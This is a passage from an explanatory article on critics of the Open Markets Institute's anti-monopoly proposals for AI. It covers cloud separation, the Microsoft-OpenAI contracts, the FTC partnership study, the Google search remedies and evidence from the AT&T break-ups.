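# Criticisms of the Open Markets Institute's Anti-Monopoly Approach to AI

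## What Open Markets proposes for AI, and who objects

The Open Markets Institute is a nonprofit think tank with offices in Washington, D.C. and Brussels. It campaigns against concentrated corporate power in many industries, including farming, health care and journalism, and advises lawmakers, competition authorities and courts on how to limit that power. Its *Submission to the Office of Science and Technology Policy's Request for Information* (2025) described the danger as private power that threatens "liberty, democracy, and prosperity". Lina Khan, who chaired the Federal Trade Commission under President Biden, worked at the institute earlier in her career.

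Since 2023 the institute has applied this program to artificial intelligence. It argues that a few established technology companies, chiefly Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Apple (the "large platforms"), already control much of the computing power, data and distribution that AI developers need. It says governments should act before this control becomes permanent. Critics say its remedies would slow innovation, weaken the United States against China or make AI development more dangerous.

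### Two views of antitrust

Antitrust law, which most countries call competition law, restricts how companies may gain and keep market power. Much of the argument over Open Markets is about what the law is for.

US courts have mostly followed the consumer welfare standard since the late 1970s. Under it, judges ask whether a company's conduct harms consumers through higher prices, lower output, worse quality or less innovation. A large market share is not illegal in itself, and a contract that hurts rivals can be lawful if buyers end up better off. The legal scholar Robert Bork gave the standard its best-known defense in 1978. Supporters value it because it gives courts a question that economic evidence can help answer and discourages judges from protecting weak competitors for their own sake.

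Open Markets takes the anti-monopoly approach, also called neo-Brandeisian after the Supreme Court justice Louis Brandeis. Its supporters hold that law should limit concentrated private power, not only its effects on prices and output. A company that controls a service others cannot do without can dictate terms to suppliers, workers and publishers, and can sway politics, even if its customers pay little or nothing. The approach also has academic defenders outside the institute. Narechania and Sitaraman (2024), law professors at Berkeley and Vanderbilt, argue that the AI market's present structure may inhibit innovation and partly cause familiar worries about AI, such as bias and privacy.

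Suppose Microsoft adds an AI assistant to Word, Excel and Outlook at no extra charge. A judge using the consumer welfare standard starts by treating this as a benefit to customers. To win, a challenger has to show that buyers lose in some other way, for instance because better independent assistants leave the market and Microsoft then raises its price or lets quality slip.

An anti-monopoly lawyer would say that Microsoft is using its position in office software, which many businesses cannot easily leave, to gain a similar position in assistants. This practice is called monopoly leverage. A rival with a better assistant must charge for it while Microsoft's is free, and the rival may lack the same access to the customer's documents and calendar. On this view, the harm occurs as soon as ownership of the office suite, rather than the quality of the assistant, decides who wins. The example resembles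 real products. *The Next Big Tech Monopoly Could Be Your Personal AI Agent* (Colville, 2026) lists 18 Microsoft products around its Copilot assistant and 29 Google products around Gemini, many of which steer users toward the company's own services.

In practice the two camps overlap. In 2001 a federal appeals court, applying mainstream antitrust law, held that Microsoft had unlawfully protected its Windows monopoly, in part through the way it built its browser into the operating system. The institute's writers also often appeal to consumer interests. Von Thun and Hanley (2024), in *Stopping Big Tech from Becoming Big AI*, concede that most of the practices they oppose target competitors rather than end users, but they predict that consumers will have fewer choices, including fewer that protect privacy and safety. The camps' disagreement is often about how much proof of future harm a regulator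 needs before stepping in. Von Thun and Hanley want a bias toward acting in advance.

### The program from 2023 to 2026

The institute published its first full program for AI, *AI in the Public Interest* (2023), in November 2023. It called for five immediate actions:

- Ban powerful platforms from discriminating among the people and businesses that rely on their essential services.
- Treat cloud computing (the renting of processing power and storage in remote data centers) as essential infrastructure, separate it from the largest platforms and regulate it as a public utility.
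- Recognize the data that large platforms collect while providing essential services as public in nature, and set public-interest rules for access to it.
- Enforce copyright aggressively against platforms that misuse the work of authors and publishers.
- Reverse the mergers, investments and partnerships through which platforms have sought control over AI development, and block new ones.

The institute wanted governments to use existing law where they could and to write new law only where strictly necessary.

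In 2024, von Thun and Hanley published a roadmap, supported by Mozilla, the organization behind the Firefox browser, that matched these aims to particular legal powers. They also explained why the institute prefers forced sales to rules of conduct. They argue that companies evade conduct rules and that regulators struggle to monitor them. In 2013, for example, the European Commission fined Microsoft for breaking a promise to show Windows users a choice of browsers. Von Thun and Hanley also acknowledge that antitrust lawsuits are slow. The Commission took seven years to decide that Google had favored its own shopping service in search results, and the appeals ended only in September 2024. A break-up that depended on winning a lawsuit first would face similar delays, which is one reason they want laws that bind dominant companies ahead of time. Their main example is the European Union's Digital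 Markets Act (DMA), which imposes fixed obligations on platforms that regulators designate as "gatekeepers".

In March 2025 the Open Markets Institute responded to the Trump administration's request for ideas on a national AI plan. It disputed the plan's focus on American dominance, arguing that fairer competition at home would strengthen US leadership and security. It repeated its demand that regulators separate cloud computing from the platforms, and it asked for public computing capacity, support for open-source AI and a system in which companies train models on creative work only after its owners opt in. It also proposed an unusual penalty under which a company that quietly changes its privacy terms to train on user data might have to delete the resulting algorithms as well as the data.

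Two reports followed in November 2026. The institute's *Same Gatekeepers, New Gateway* concerns AI agents, assistants that can shop, book travel or deal with public services on a person's behalf. Colville argues in his article that if one agent becomes the interface through which a person does nearly everything online, its owner can charge merchants high commissions, favor advertisers and use personal data to set individual prices. Users have a defense against this only if they can switch agents easily. So far this is a forecast. Colville writes that six companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, had released personal agents since the middle of 2026. He bases his case on the advantage that Google, Meta and Microsoft get from products they already own.

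The institute's robotaxi report, *Right of Way*, calls for "breaking up Waymo and Google Maps". Google's parent company, Alphabet, owns both, so the phrase most likely means putting the self-driving business and the map service under separate owners. The institute rejects government equity stakes in AI companies as a remedy, calling the idea "fundamentally unworkable" in *The Corner Newsletter* (2026).

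### What the remedies would change

Structural separation is a rule or order that forbids one company to own two related businesses. The American Prospect explains that it is meant to remove the conflict of interest that arises when one company is supplier, customer, competitor and investor in the same industry. For AI, the institute's main target is cloud computing. Its 2025 report, *Engineering the Cloud Commons*, proposes that Amazon, Microsoft and Google spin off Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud as independent companies. The institute says these three companies hold two-thirds of global cloud capacity.

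Making Amazon's cloud business independent, with no AI models of its own and no stakes in model developers, would remove its motive to favor certain models. Amazon's Bedrock service gives customers access to models from several developers, including Amazon itself and Anthropic, in which Amazon has invested. Von Thun and Hanley point out that little prevents Amazon from promoting its own and Anthropic's models over others. In *Taming the Hyperscalers*, von Thun and Colville would also accept a milder version for Europe, called functional separation, in which the owner keeps the cloud business but has to run it at arm's length.

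Separation would sacrifice some advantages of integration that the roadmap treats as harms. Von Thun and Hanley object that a company with both chips and a cloud can tune its hardware to its own AI services, and that a company with both AI models and an operating system can integrate them "more seamlessly". They see these as ways of shutting out rivals. An economist applying the consumer welfare standard would count them as benefits to customers and ask how much performance or convenience a forced sale would destroy, which the roadmap does not estimate.

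Utility regulation would govern how the cloud companies operate, whoever owned them. The Open Markets Institute wants a dedicated regulator that could require audits, stress tests, environmental reports and easy transfer of data between providers. Most importantly, the companies would have to serve every customer on fair and equal terms, a duty modeled on the common carriage rules that long applied to railroads and telegraph companies. Microsoft, for example, could not reserve scarce chips for a favored AI developer or offer it a special price, and a startup could demand the same terms as a larger customer. Von Thun and Hanley believe US courts could impose this duty on technology companies under state common law, but they acknowledge that the theory is untested there.

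Unwinding partnerships would affect Microsoft's ties to OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's investments in Anthropic. Regulators could cancel exclusive or preferential terms, and might order a platform to sell its stake. But merger law usually applies only when one company gains control of another. EU law requires "decisive influence", which usually means at least half of the voting rights. UK law requires only "material influence", which the UK authority associates with a stake of about 25 percent. Von Thun and Hanley suggest that the EU move toward the UK test, or that enforcers challenge the partnerships under laws against cartels and other anticompetitive agreements.

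The last two remedies rely more on public money than on prohibitions. One is public computing capacity, which would expand facilities such as the Department of Energy's supercomputers and the National AI Research Resource, a federal program that gives researchers access to computing power, along with networks of smaller sites. Startups, universities and small businesses would get priority. The institute does not want the state to replace private cloud companies, but it would move government contracts away from the three largest, Amazon, Microsoft and Google.

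Government support for open-source AI would help developers who disclose their training data as well as their model weights, the numerical values a model learns in training. This test is stricter than the one for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run but whose training data may remain secret. Meta might not meet it. Von Thun and Hanley complained in 2024 that Meta called its models open source even though its license barred developers from using them to train rival language models and required any business with more than 700 million users to get a separate license.

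### Breaking up a platform and breaking up a lab

These proposals would divide large platforms. None of the main recommendations in the 2023 program, the 2024 roadmap, the 2025 submission or the cloud reports would split a frontier lab (a company that develops the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind). The robotaxi proposal would divide Alphabet's holdings, but Waymo makes self-driving cars and is not a frontier lab.

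In the roadmap, von Thun and Hanley write that ownership separation "could conceivably" apply between AI foundation models (large general-purpose models on which other companies build products) and operating systems. Google DeepMind is a difficult case because it is a frontier lab inside a large platform company. Under such a rule, Alphabet would have to give up either its Android operating system or its Gemini models. The lab might get a new owner or lose its privileged place on Android phones, but it would not be broken up.

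Other anti-monopoly groups go further. The AI Now Institute, a research organization critical of the technology industry, published *Promote a Sharp-Edged Competition Toolkit to De-Rig the AI Market*, which gives a ban on foundation model companies entering other AI markets as one example of structural separation. Such a ban could force OpenAI to choose between its models and the products it builds on them. Objections to breaking up the labs therefore apply more to AI Now than to Open Markets.

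Open Markets mostly proposes rules of conduct for the labs, which OpenAI and Anthropic could be subject to without being broken up. In its response to the European Commission's review of the DMA, it asked regulators to designate dominant AI assistants under the law at once and to investigate whether foundation models need their own category. It also said the law should cover harms such as restrictions on access to models and discriminatory terms for the software connections through which other companies use them.

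The structural remedies would still affect the labs, since a lab that relies on a platform for money and computing power could lose favorable terms when regulators cancel a partnership. Critics who say the program would make frontier development harder to finance are therefore responding to something the institute does propose. The institute also hasn't promised to leave the labs intact. Its current program page, *Envisioning and Governing AI in the Public Interest*, names OpenAI and Anthropic alongside Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon as the powerful corporations leading the change, and von Thun and Hanley's principle of breaking up vertically integrated companies that restrict competition has no exception for labs. Critics can fairly argue that this principle could one day apply to OpenAI, as long as they present that as an inference.

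### The critics

The objections come from three groups. Antitrust scholars who favor the consumer welfare standard argue that the anti-monopoly approach would penalize size and integration even when they give customers better or cheaper products, and would therefore reduce innovation. The technology industry mainly argues that breaking up or burdening American companies would help their Chinese competitors. Some people concerned with AI safety fear that more competition would push labs to race and skimp on precautions, and that antitrust law would deter labs from agreeing to slow down. Open Markets rejects an antitrust exemption as the solution to that last problem.

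Many of these critics address the wider anti-monopoly movement or a particular law, and do not mention Open Markets by name. One example is *The DMA Meets the New Intermediaries*, a white paper from the International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE), which studies regulation through economics. The paper accepts that worries about entrenched platforms remain important, but warns that the DMA reflects a view of digital markets centered on those platforms and could soon be out of date, because its drafters did not have AI specifically in mind. Open Markets also thinks the law fits AI badly, and wants the Commission to extend it.

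## Market data and contracts: is there a monopoly to correct?

The Open Markets Institute's claim that AI is already concentrated relies mainly on two figures, both in its 2025 submission: the three largest cloud companies hold two-thirds of the world market, and Nvidia holds 90% of the market for graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips on which developers train and run most AI models. Critics reply that new companies keep entering the markets for models and applications, and that the large platforms are not clearly winning there. Much of this disagreement arises because the two sides measure different layers of the industry.

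### Concentration by layer

Both figures date from 2024, and neither measures AI computing directly. The cloud figure covers rented computing of all kinds, including ordinary websites and databases. The Nvidia figure comes from a news story about the GPU market as a whole and leaves out the specialized AI chips that Google and Amazon design themselves. *How to Regulate the Cloud* (2025) also gives the three companies two-thirds of the market, so the cloud estimate has at least been stable.

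Jonathan Barnett, a law professor at the University of Southern California, sets out the critics' case in detail in *A "Minority Report" on Antitrust Policy in the Generative AI Ecosystem* (2026). He lists leading US providers at each layer as of August 2025. The table below condenses his list and adds the available market shares.

| Layer | Providers Barnett lists | Market share |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Nvidia, AMD and Intel; six other technology companies have their own AI chips | Nvidia: 90% of GPUs (2024) |
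| Cloud | Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Oracle | First three: two-thirds worldwide (2024) |
| Models | Eight independent developers and six large technology companies | None given |
| Chatbots | Eight, including ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot and Gemini | ChatGPT: about 75% in the US (December 2025) |
| Image, video and music tools | Eleven or twelve of each kind | None given |

The number of competitors grows as one moves from chips toward consumer products. Barnett attributes this to cost, since chips and data centers need enormous investment, while an application needs much less and can find a niche. He calls the evidence anecdotal, and a list of competitors doesn't show how many customers each one has. Eight chatbots compete, but OpenAI's ChatGPT had about 75% of the market in December 2025, against 9.4% for Microsoft's Copilot, 7.4% for Perplexity and almost 6% for Google's Gemini. These shares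 come from StatCounter, which counts the visits that chatbots send to websites, so they may miss people who use an assistant inside Word or Google Search. Still, OpenAI's lead supports the critics' point that owning a search engine or an office suite did not guarantee Google or Microsoft first place.

The evidence on the model layer is harder to interpret. Barnett's own investment tables show that five of the eight developers he treats as independent (AI21, Anthropic, Databricks, Mistral and OpenAI) have taken money from Google, Amazon or Microsoft. One recent entrant is itself a platform. *Microsoft Reduces OpenAI Dependency With In-House Frontier Models* (Sweezy, 2026) reports that Microsoft now builds its own frontier models. There is less evidence on prices. Barnett cites a June 2025 report that OpenAI was offering business users its most advanced models at a significant discount to Microsoft's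 competing products, as one would expect from rivals, even those that are also partners.

The International Center for Law & Economics makes a similar case. In *Comments of the International Center for Law & Economics*, Manne, Auer and colleagues (2024) told the US Justice Department that if large stores of data decided who wins in AI, Google and Meta should have beaten OpenAI and the image generator Midjourney. They add that free open models let startups skip the cost of initial training. They also warn regulators against treating AI as a single market, since AI products may compete with products that don't use AI. They worry most that holding back the large platforms would protect whichever AI company currently leads. *Don't Freeze the AI Race at the Starting Line*, a more recent post on the center's blog, Truth on the Market, takes the same position and compares the industry to "a street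 fight".

These are strong arguments against the theory that data is an unbeatable advantage, but they are less relevant to the institute's two figures, which concern chips and cloud computing. A startup that needs no special data may still need to rent data centers from Amazon or Microsoft.

### Partnerships as a division of labor

Barnett writes mainly about the deals between platforms and model developers, which he sees as a division of labor in which developers supply research talent and platforms supply money and computing power. Training a leading model costs so much, with such a high risk of loss, that venture capital funds may refuse to pay for it, and a company with no revenue can't easily sell shares to the public. OpenAI may therefore have been unable to enter the market without Microsoft's money and data centers. They also helped OpenAI overtake Google, whose researchers had published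 the transformer, the design behind modern chatbots, in 2017.

Barnett concludes that a rule against such deals would leave model development to companies rich enough to do everything themselves. He accuses critics of the partnerships of the "nirvana fallacy", the economist Harold Demsetz's term for judging a real arrangement against an unattainable ideal. By that reasoning, critics of the Microsoft deal should explain how OpenAI could have entered the market as quickly without it. The institute's proposal for public computing capacity is one possible answer, though no public program on that scale was open to OpenAI in 2019.

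Barnett supports his reading with investment records from the database Crunchbase. Between July 2019 and December 2025, Alphabet invested in 136 AI companies, only two of which developed foundation models. Microsoft backed several of OpenAI's competitors, including Mistral and Inflection. Barnett thinks the companies are hedging because they don't know which layer will make money, and "seeding" an industry that will later buy their services.

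His total of 648 companies across 13 investors adds up each investor's list, so it counts AI21 five times. He also gives Microsoft 25 AI investments in his table but about 96 in the text. More importantly, the number of investments can't show who has power over whom. Tech Policy Press's *Big Cloud is Building Power Via Pervasive Investments* uses the same database and describes a "cumulative form of dependence" on the cloud companies. Telling cooperation from dependence requires knowing the terms of the deals.

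Barnett criticizes regulators in the United States, the European Union and the United Kingdom for investigating AI partnerships before anyone has shown harm. His title compares them to the "PreCrime" police unit in the film *Minority Report*, which arrests people for murders they have not yet committed. The US Justice Department even asked a court to make Google report every investment in an AI company. Barnett fears that this scrutiny will discourage useful deals. His criticism also applies to von Thun and Hanley, who openly favor acting in advance.

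However, antitrust already relies on prediction. US merger law blocks deals whose effect "may be substantially to lessen competition", and Barnett's warning that intervention would keep new developers out is also a forecast. Choosing between such forecasts means judging whether it would be worse to block a useful deal or allow a harmful one. On copyright, Barnett is closer to the institute than to the AI companies because he thinks developers' unlicensed use of creative work is the market failure that most needs fixing.

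### Would a cloud monopolist want to own the models?

The institute's concern about monopoly leverage depends on the assumption that a company with power in cloud computing gains by extending that power to AI models. From the 1950s onward, economists and lawyers associated with the University of Chicago, including Robert Bork and Richard Posner, disputed the general assumption that a monopolist gains by extending its power into a second market. Economists call their reasoning the single-monopoly-profit argument.

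Suppose users will pay at most 100 for an AI service that needs cloud computing and a model. Cloud computing costs 10 to provide and has only one seller. The model costs 20 to provide, and competition among its many sellers holds its price at 20. The cloud seller can therefore charge 80, bringing the total to 100, and earn 80 − 10 = 70.

Now suppose the cloud seller takes over the model business and sells the whole service itself. It receives 100, pays costs of 10 + 20 = 30, and earns 70, the same as before. It can't add a profit on the model, because users would leave if the price rose above 100.

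The cloud seller even benefits from good independent developers. If they learn to provide the model for 15, competition lowers its price to 15, the cloud seller can charge 85, and its profit rises to 75. By this argument, a monopolist that moves into models probably does so because it can make them more cheaply or combine them better with its cloud. But users in the example pay 100 throughout. The argument shows that the takeover does no additional harm, but the original cloud monopoly still costs users 70.

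The result holds only if the cloud seller can already collect the full 70, but the real cloud market has three large sellers and some smaller ones. Developers must also compete hard enough to keep model prices near cost. Most importantly, the cloud monopoly must be safe whatever happens in the market for models.

Barnett accepts an exception when that last assumption fails. If independent models made it easy for users to move between clouds, new cloud sellers would enter, the price of cloud would fall to its cost of 10, and the monopolist would lose the 70 it had been earning. It would then do better to drive independent models out, even if its own model were so poor that users would pay only 90 for the service. It would earn 90 − 30 = 60, which is less than 70 but more than the zero it would earn otherwise. This is called foreclosure, which means cutting rivals off from an input or from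 customers they need to compete.

The standard example is Microsoft's treatment of Netscape in the 1990s, which led to the 2001 ruling against Microsoft. Netscape made a popular web browser that might have become a platform for software that didn't depend on Windows. Microsoft bundled its own browser with Windows for free and used nearly exclusive contracts to keep Netscape out of the main distribution channels. AOL later bought Netscape and eventually withdrew the browser. Barnett calls the court's theory of harm economically coherent, but says it applies only if the excluded rival is at least as efficient as the firm excluding it. He also thinks it is debatable whether the harm outweighed the benefit of a free browser.

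The exception matters most where an AI product might replace a platform's main business. A chatbot that answers questions may take users away from Google Search, as Barnett himself notes, and an agent that writes and files documents could reduce the need for Office. By contrast, a popular model running on Amazon's cloud brings Amazon more business. Barnett doubts that foreclosure will happen in either case, because Google, Amazon and Apple can all offer bundles to match Microsoft's. An anti-monopoly lawyer would object that this is competition among large platforms, and that a developer without a platform has to partner with one. Barnett answers that antitrust protects competition rather than any particular competitor.

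### The Microsoft-OpenAI contracts

The best-documented partnership gives each side something to use. Its terms have loosened in stages:

- In 2019 Microsoft made its first investment of $1 billion. OpenAI initially agreed to use Microsoft's Azure as its only cloud provider, and Microsoft's commitment later grew to about $13 billion.
- In January 2025 the companies replaced exclusivity with a right of first refusal, so that OpenAI had to offer Microsoft the chance to supply computing capacity before going elsewhere.
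- In October 2025 Microsoft gave up that right.
- In April 2026 Microsoft's license to OpenAI's technology, which lasts until 2032, became non-exclusive. According to OpenAI's *Next Phase of Microsoft Partnership*, it can now sell all its products through any cloud provider.

Barnett argues that the 2025 changes show Microsoft could not lock OpenAI in. OpenAI had signed cloud deals with Oracle in June 2024, with the specialist provider CoreWeave for $11.9 billion in March 2025 and with Google in June 2025. The April 2026 agreement continues the trend he described, but it also shows that he overstated how open the relationship was. His article, current to the end of 2025, says OpenAI's license to Microsoft was non-exclusive, but PPC Land's *Microsoft and OpenAI rewrite the deal* reports that it was exclusive until April 2026. Malik's *Microsoft Gives Up Exclusive Rights to OpenAI Models Amid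 Partnership Reset* (2026) explains that, under the earlier agreement, some of the products other companies use to build on OpenAI's models were available only on Azure.

It is also unclear why Microsoft made concessions. No regulator ordered them, which supports Barnett's view that OpenAI's bargaining power was enough. But regulators in several countries were examining the partnership during these years, including when Microsoft gave up its observer seat on OpenAI's board in July 2024. Antitrust pressure may have helped produce the freedom that Barnett cites as a reason for leaving the partnership alone.

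The financial ties remain large. Microsoft kept its 27% stake, according to The Next Web's *Microsoft drops its exclusive licence to OpenAI's technology*, and OpenAI will share revenue with it until 2030, up to a cap. OpenAI plans to buy a further $250 billion of Azure services, according to 24matins' *OpenAI rapporte 10 milliards de dollars à Microsoft en seulement trois mois* (2026). In the quarter that ended in September 2026, OpenAI brought Microsoft $10 billion, about 11% of Microsoft's total revenue, according to the company filing cited in Bishop's *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* (2026).

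Microsoft and OpenAI depend on each other. Corden (2026), in *"Around 70%" of Microsoft's AI business still depends ENTIRELY on OpenAI*, describes Microsoft's reliance on OpenAI as a serious risk. Yet Microsoft earns money whether a customer chooses Copilot or ChatGPT. This fits the single-monopoly-profit argument, in which a cloud seller is happy to let others make the models. It also fits the institute's complaint that even the most successful new lab has to pay an established platform.

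### The FTC study and the Google ruling

The Federal Trade Commission has seen contracts that outsiders have not. In January 2024 it ordered five companies to provide information on three partnerships: Microsoft's with OpenAI, and Amazon's and Google's with Anthropic. The resulting staff report, *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), found that the developers had to spend a large part of the money they received on their investor's cloud services. In return they got discounted computing power and access to the investors' customers. The investors got shares of revenue, some exclusive rights and, to varying degrees, a say in the developers' decisions.

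Some details support the institute's concerns more directly. At least one cloud company could see the output of its partner's models and planned to train its own models on it. Another wrote in 2023 that it could not serve "a growing number of startups" that needed short bursts of GPU capacity. FTC staff did not know whether that shortage had continued, and it may have been due more to a lack of chips than to any wish to exclude rivals. Lina Khan, then the FTC's chair, said in the agency's announcement that such partnerships could "create lock-in" and deprive startups of key inputs.

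The FTC staff made more limited claims. They described limited access to computing, higher costs of switching clouds and the platforms' access to sensitive information as "areas to watch". They made no finding of illegal conduct and wrote that measuring the effect on competition was beyond the report's scope. Two Republican commissioners supported publication but objected to the section on possible effects. In *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, Ferguson (2025), joined by Melissa Holyoak, called that section speculation drawn from a quick study of only three deals. They still wanted the FTC to make sure that large platforms "do not control AI innovators" as a way to weaken a competitive threat, which is close to the exception Barnett accepts.

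In the Google search case, Judge Amit Mehta ruled in 2024 that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search. In September 2025 he banned exclusive distribution contracts and ordered Google to share some search data, but he refused to make it sell the Chrome browser and rejected a possible later sale of Android (Congressional Research Service, *Federal Court Endorses Behavioral Remedies, Rejects Structural Relief*, 2025). The rise of generative AI as a potential rival to Google's search engine played a key part in the decision, according to DLA Piper's *Federal court orders remedies in Google antitrust case* (2025).

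Critics of break-ups can cite this as a sign that new technology may weaken a monopoly without a forced sale. But Mehta treated AI both as a threat to Google's monopoly and as a market into which Google might extend it, and his ban on exclusive contracts also covers Google's Gemini app. In a statement quoted in Digiday's *Angry and disappointed, if not surprised*, the Justice Department said the ruling recognized the need to stop Google from using "the same anticompetitive tactics" for AI. Google may still pay to be the default on phones and browsers, for AI services as well as search. In *US Court's Remedies Not Enough Given Google Can Continue to Pay*, Sharma (2025) considers this a serious gap.

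### The institute's reply

In *It's Not Too Late to Stop the Monopolization of AI*, Hanley and von Thun accept that the field looks competitive but call this "largely an illusion". They argue that new products keep appearing while the established companies own the chips, cloud and data those products need. The contracts support part of this argument. OpenAI can now choose among clouds, but the largest still belong to companies that compete with it in AI.

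The institute also argues that some harms do not show up in prices. Its 2025 submission notes that Amazon cut off WikiLeaks in 2010 under political pressure and suspended the social network Parler after the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021. Google and Amazon also blocked a technique that the messaging service Signal used to get around censorship in countries such as Egypt and Iran. The institute fears that organizations barred by the largest cloud companies have few other ways to reach the public. It adds that a single attack could hit hospitals, banks and governments that all depend on a few suppliers, and that AI companies take value from publishers by using their work without payment. After the Google ruling, its director Barry Lynn did not mention prices in his statement in Open Markets Institute's *Open Markets Responds to Google Search Remedies Decision* (2025), but complained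 of a threat to "US democracy and the liberty of every American".

These examples show real power over speech, but they don't all support the same remedy. If Amazon spun off its cloud business, the new company would have the same customers and the same ability to drop Parler. A failure at one of the three clouds would affect just as many hospitals. Separation addresses a different problem, the temptation for cloud companies to favor their own AI products. A duty to serve all customers on equal terms would protect speech better than separation would, and adding suppliers would do more to improve resilience. The institute also supports both of these measures, so this criticism applies only to its argument for separation.

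### What better data could settle

Several of these disputes are about facts. Current shares of AI computing, rather than cloud computing in general, would show how concentrated the upper layers are. Regulators could also compare the prices and waiting times that Microsoft, Amazon and Google give their partners and other developers. If developers of similar size and reliability consistently got worse terms than the partners, and the platforms' costs couldn't explain the difference, the division of labor Barnett describes would look more like foreclosure. If OpenAI moved a large share of its work to other clouds without losing access or paying heavy penalties, the institute's claim of dependence would weaken.

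Even perfect data would not settle some other disputes. Barnett and the institute could agree on every price and still disagree about Parler, because he supports the consumer welfare standard, while the institute thinks no private company should have that much control over who can publish.

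## Past break-ups and foreign comparisons: innovation and the contest with China

Many critics of the anti-monopoly approach argue that shrinking the large platforms would slow American AI research and help China. Nobody has yet broken up an AI company, so the evidence comes from older cases, mainly AT&T and Xerox, and from competition rules in Europe and China.

### The case for size

Frontier AI needs chips, data centers and electricity on a scale that few companies can afford. The largest technology companies promised $320 billion in AI investment for 2025 alone, according to the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank. *Tip of the Iceberg* (Aka 2025) adds that these companies spend more on research and development than most countries do and accept billions of dollars in losses on risky long-term projects. Aka writes for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF),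 a Washington think tank that has published much of this argument.

Much of the money comes from older products. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Current Antitrust Actions Endanger America's AI Edge* cites Instagram, which brought in 27% of Meta's revenue in 2021. The FTC sued to make Meta sell Instagram, but Meta won the case in November 2025.

Prince, Sokol and Zhu (2025), in *Ensuring Antitrust Actually Promotes Competition in the Digital Economy*, argue, like Barnett, that independent labs need the platforms' money. They point out that the Justice Department, citing a risk of "unintended consequences in the evolving AI space", dropped its demand that Google sell its AI investments. Critics also expect Chinese companies to gain whatever American ones lose. ITIF's *US Antitrust as an Anti-Competitiveness Weapon* (2025) predicts that Chinese companies will dominate US markets if enforcement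 continues on its present course.

Prince and colleagues disclose that the Computer & Communications Industry Association, whose members include Google, Amazon and Meta, paid for their report. They also disclose that all three of them had done sponsored research or consulting for Google in the previous three years.

These critics mainly target government lawsuits, and their argument fits some of Open Markets' proposals better than others. An independent Amazon Web Services could keep its customers and continue building data centers. But money from Amazon's retail business or Google's advertising would no longer fund the cloud business, and the cloud companies could no longer own stakes in labs. The argument from size therefore applies most directly to the institute's plans to unwind partnerships. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's funding argument alone would excuse almost any monopoly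 whose owner spent the profits on AI, but the group also considers the cases against Meta and Google weak on their merits.

### AT&T in 1956 and 1984

Critics often cite the decline of Bell Labs, the AT&T laboratory where scientists invented the transistor and the solar cell. ITIF (2022) blames the 1984 break-up of AT&T for that decline and for the dominance of European and Asian companies in telephone equipment. Shawn DuBravac, who once worked in the Justice Department's antitrust division, makes a similar point about AT&T's cuts to the laboratory's funding in PYMNTS's *Breakup of Meta, Google May Spur New AI Innovation Wave, Analysts Say*.

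The government had first tried to break up AT&T in 1949, by separating it from Western Electric, the subsidiary that made its telephones and other equipment. The Defense Department, which relied on AT&T's Bell Labs for military research, lobbied against the split, and the defense secretary warned that it would be "contrary to the vital interests of our nation". In 1956 the government settled for a weaker remedy, under which AT&T kept Western Electric but had to license 7,820 patents free of charge and stay out of other industries.

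*How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues, 2017) measured the effect of the free licenses by comparing each Bell patent with others from the same year and technology class that had been cited equally often before the lawsuit. When a new patent cites an older one, its inventor is usually building on the earlier work. Over the first five years, other companies' citations of Bell's patents rose by 17% relative to the comparison group. The increase was 32% among startups and individual inventors and about 6% among large, old companies.

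ITIF's *America Needs Big Tech to Beat Big China* (2024) complains that the licensing of Bell's technology let foreign companies such as Siemens and Ericsson get the transistor for very little money. But American companies got it too. Gordon Moore, a co-founder of Intel, credited the lawsuit with letting the independent US semiconductor industry "really get started".

In telecommunications, the industry the lawsuit was about, Watzinger and colleagues found no increase. Bell's local telephone companies still bought their equipment from Western Electric and refused to connect other makers' telephones, so a rival could use Bell's patents but had almost nobody to sell to. This supports Open Markets' view that access rules may fail when the dominant company also controls how products reach customers. A startup with cheap computing power could also struggle to find customers if Microsoft and Google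 steered office workers to their own AI assistants.

The Justice Department sued AT&T again in 1974, and this time the suit led to a break-up. In January 1984 seven new regional companies took over local telephone service. They had to give every long-distance carrier equal access to their networks and could not make equipment. AT&T kept its long-distance business, Western Electric and Bell Labs.

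Watzinger and Schnitzer (2022), in *The Breakup of the Bell System and its Impact on US Innovation*, compared technologies where Bell had been active with similar ones where it had not. Patenting by US inventors followed the same trend in both groups until AT&T agreed to the break-up in 1982. From then until 1990, patenting in Bell's fields was 19% higher than expected from the comparison group, or about 1,065 extra patents a year. The 95% confidence interval runs from 7% to 31%, so the direction of the effect is much clearer than its size.

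Watzinger and Schnitzer used a weighted mix of IBM, Kodak and General Electric, whose earlier patenting had matched Bell's, to estimate how Bell's own research would have fared without the break-up. Bell's successors filed about 107 fewer patents a year than this mix, a drop of 24%, but about 16 more high-impact patents, meaning patents among the most-cited tenth in their field.

Critics are therefore right that the break-up reduced Bell's output, but other companies more than made up for it, and Bell's best work did not suffer in those years. The study stops in 1990, so it can't explain the laboratory's later decline. Its main estimate leaves out foreign inventors, whose US patents increased as well, so it doesn't refute ITIF's complaint about foreign equipment makers.

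Prince and colleagues doubt that the break-up was necessary. Canada opened its telephone market without one, US regulators had let customers connect other companies' telephones since 1968, and several of the regional companies later merged again. Watzinger and Schnitzer answer that regulators had spent more than 60 years trying rules of conduct, and that the extra patents came on top of whatever those rules had achieved. But in ProMarket's *When Considering Breaking Up Big Tech We Should Look Back to AT&T* (2023), they write that the costs of break-ups can be enormous and that governments should first look for cheaper ways to get the same benefits.

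The AT&T research also bears on the Open Markets Institute's claim, in its 2025 submission, that "empirical research" shows dominant companies innovate less than startups. The submission cites no study. A Bell Labs engineer developed an answering machine in 1934, but AT&T's managers kept it secret because they feared people would use the telephone less if their calls might be recorded. This is an example of what economists call the replacement effect, in which a monopolist gains less than a newcomer from a new product because it replaces some of the monopolist's existing sales. Google's slowness in turning the transformer into a chatbot may be a modern case. But AT&T also invented the transistor, so the institute's claim is too sweeping.

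### IG Farben and Xerox

In 1952 the Allied powers split up IG Farben, Germany's largest chemical company, because of its importance to the Nazi war economy. They created BASF, Bayer, Hoechst and about a dozen smaller companies, largely along the borders of their occupation zones. Since the Allies weren't trying to promote innovation, economists can treat the break-up almost as an experiment.

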